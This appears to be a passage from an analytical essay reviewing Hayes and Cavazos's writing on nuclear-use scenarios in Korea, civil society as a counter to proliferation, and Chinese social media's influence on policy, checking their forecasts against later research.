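Hayes and Cavazos described one way an artillery exchange in Korea could lead to nuclear war, a scenario they took from Bruce Bennett of RAND. The exchange leads South Korea to push the border north to protect Seoul. North Korea shells the city to stop the advance, then uses chemical weapons when that fails. Heavy civilian losses put pressure on the United States to reply with nuclear weapons. The scenario depends on a chemical attack, which Cavazos left out of his artillery study.

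Cavazos and Hayes thought that North Korea had fewer than ten warheads and no reliable way to deliver them beyond its own territory. They expected North Korea to use them near the border, to block the corridors enemy troops might advance through. By 2017, according to Roy, US officials had to treat a North Korean nuclear strike on the American mainland as a credible risk.

If the North Korean state collapsed, the government could lose control of its nuclear weapons during a civil war, and one faction might use them to keep out South Korean or other foreign troops. Warheads and the skills to make them could also leave the country. Hayes and Cavazos reported that perhaps 200 North Koreans had those skills, and people are harder to guard than material. Another paper listed by the NDU WMD Center proposes that South Korea, the United States and China prepare to treat the weapons in such a crisis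 as "proliferation risks", which would give Washington and Beijing a shared reason to secure them and avoid interfering with each other.

In the confusion of such a war, an attack might go unclaimed. If a bomb destroyed Seoul, Tokyo, Beijing or Guam, Hayes and Cavazos wrote, "we may never know who pulled the trigger". Deterrence depends on knowing whom to punish, and while investigators could learn something about a bomb's origin from its debris, perhaps they could not do so before leaders felt forced to respond.

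Hayes and Cavazos also considered a war over Taiwan, where China might not apply its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. They linked this danger to Korea, because a war in either place would tie down American forces and could tempt someone to act in the other.

Cavazos and Hayes rated the spread of nuclear weapons to every state in the region as the greatest danger, with non-state groups perhaps second. They counted attacks on reactors and stored fuel among the threats from non-state groups, citing the loss of cooling at Fukushima in 2011. Such an attack could force whole cities to evacuate, but it would not involve a nuclear weapon, so including it stretches the term "next-use".

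Davis and Bennett took a different approach in *Nuclear Use Cases for Contemplating Crisis and Conflict on the Korean Peninsula*, part of a later project in which Nautilus participated. They considered how fear, fatalism, grandiosity or ill health might lead a ruler to use nuclear weapons first, and asked which circumstances governments should avoid rather than estimating likelihoods. This is more useful for planning than a claim that the overall risk is rising.

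### Civil society as a remedy

Hayes and Cavazos thought that treaties, inspections and sanctions might stabilise the region but would not remove the causes of proliferation. They argued that only cooperation built on civil society could replace nuclear weapons as a source of security. They used "civil society" to mean citizens' groups, researchers and networks outside government and business. Such groups could hold dialogues with North Korea when governments would not, run projects inside the country, and check official claims with satellite images. Cavazos's artillery study, with its amateur map of military sites, was an example of this kind of work.

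These networks produced a new version of the nuclear-weapon-free zone that Cavazos had supported in 2012. Japan and South Korea would set up the zone first, and North Korea could join later, or join at once without yet complying. As North Korea disarmed, the nuclear powers would extend their promises not to attack it. This addresses one problem with the 2012 proposal, because the zone would no longer have to wait for North Korea, but it still gives Kim little reason to finish disarming.

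Hayes and Cavazos could cite past successes. Protests helped force American nuclear weapons out of Japan in 1960 and Okinawa in the early 1970s, and the democratic movement of 1987 prepared the way for their removal from South Korea in 1991. New Zealand banned visits by nuclear warships.

But in all these cases the public was pressing an elected government, or the United States through one of its allies. If citizens can restrain only open societies, their success could give closed states an advantage. Hayes and Cavazos conceded that civil society had left Soviet nuclear forces "almost completely unaffected", and that little had changed since. They argued, however, using China as their main evidence, that secrecy is becoming harder to keep, which makes weapons programmes run by the state alone "increasingly not viable".

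### Chinese social media

This part of the chapter grew out of Hayes and Cavazos (2013), in *Internet Events, Social Media and National Security in China*. They had presented many of its findings at a conference co-organised by Peking University. The headline of a Chinese news report named Cavazos alongside the claim that participatory politics was rising in China. He probably gave the talk, and this may be the joint work to which he contributed most.

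The 2013 crisis was one of their main examples. By 11 April, users of China's two largest microblogging services had posted about 3.7 million messages on North Korea's threats. Many were hostile to Pyongyang, and some blamed Beijing for having "raised a dog that bites the ones who feed it". Hayes and Cavazos argued that such outbursts put pressure on officials, especially younger ones who read and posted online.

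The chapter repeats a forecast that 87% of the population would be online by 2015, although in the earlier paper they had estimated 53%, or 700 million people. The lower estimate was much closer. The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, later put the number of users at more than 730 million, just over half the population. They also calculated that 230,000 people sharing a post with 500 followers each would reach 1.1 million readers. Those numbers multiply to 115 million, so they either made an error or assumed, without saying so, that about 1% of followers would read it.

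The evidence of influence on policy is even weaker. Hayes and Cavazos cited a computer model that reproduced two Chinese scandals fairly well, one over baby milk powder and the other over privacy software, but they knew of no such model for foreign policy. They admitted that they could "only conjecture" how online anger reached the leadership, and noted that China's alliance with North Korea had survived the anger of 2013.

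Research on censorship gives them partial support. In *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) analysed millions of posts from nearly 1,400 services, collected before censors could remove them. They found that censors tolerated criticism of the government but suppressed collective expression, which would explain how insults about North Korea policy could remain online without threatening the party. Organised movements drove the successes in Japan and South Korea, but people in China are not allowed to organise in this way.

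In *Social Media and Collective Action in China*, Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2024) studied 13.2 billion posts and found that social media helped protests and strikes spread between cities from 2009 to 2017, despite strict censorship. This supports Hayes and Cavazos's 2013 prediction that "heavy-handed control" would fail, which they made after Beijing had begun to threaten prison for people whose "rumors" drew more than 5,000 views or 500 shares. Such control did not fully succeed, but these protests concerned matters such as corruption and pollution, and China expanded its nuclear forces in the same years. Public opinion may affect how Beijing talks about North Korea, but there is no sign that it has restrained either country's arsenal.

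### Writing after the chapter

Nautilus published the chapter online in September 2015 and still described Cavazos as an associate. Its list of Hayes's publications includes several later pieces he wrote with Cavazos. In early 2016 they wrote about North Korea's "smaller H-bomb" and reviewed Kim's policy of building the economy and nuclear forces together for the journal *Asian Survey*. They also wrote about jet fuel sanctions with David von Hippel. Their last joint piece on the list is a commentary on the risks of economic restructuring in North Korea, published by an Italian institute on 6 May 2016. The list covers only Hayes's work, so Cavazos may have published alone or with others after that date.

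Hayes later wrote about nuclear command and control, and about the danger that a social media storm could trigger a nuclear war. The second subject continues a theme of the work on China, but Cavazos is not listed as an author of any of these pieces. Information warfare is one of his two main stated interests, and his writing on it seems to consist mostly of the work on Chinese social media. No statement by him on artificial intelligence is on record.
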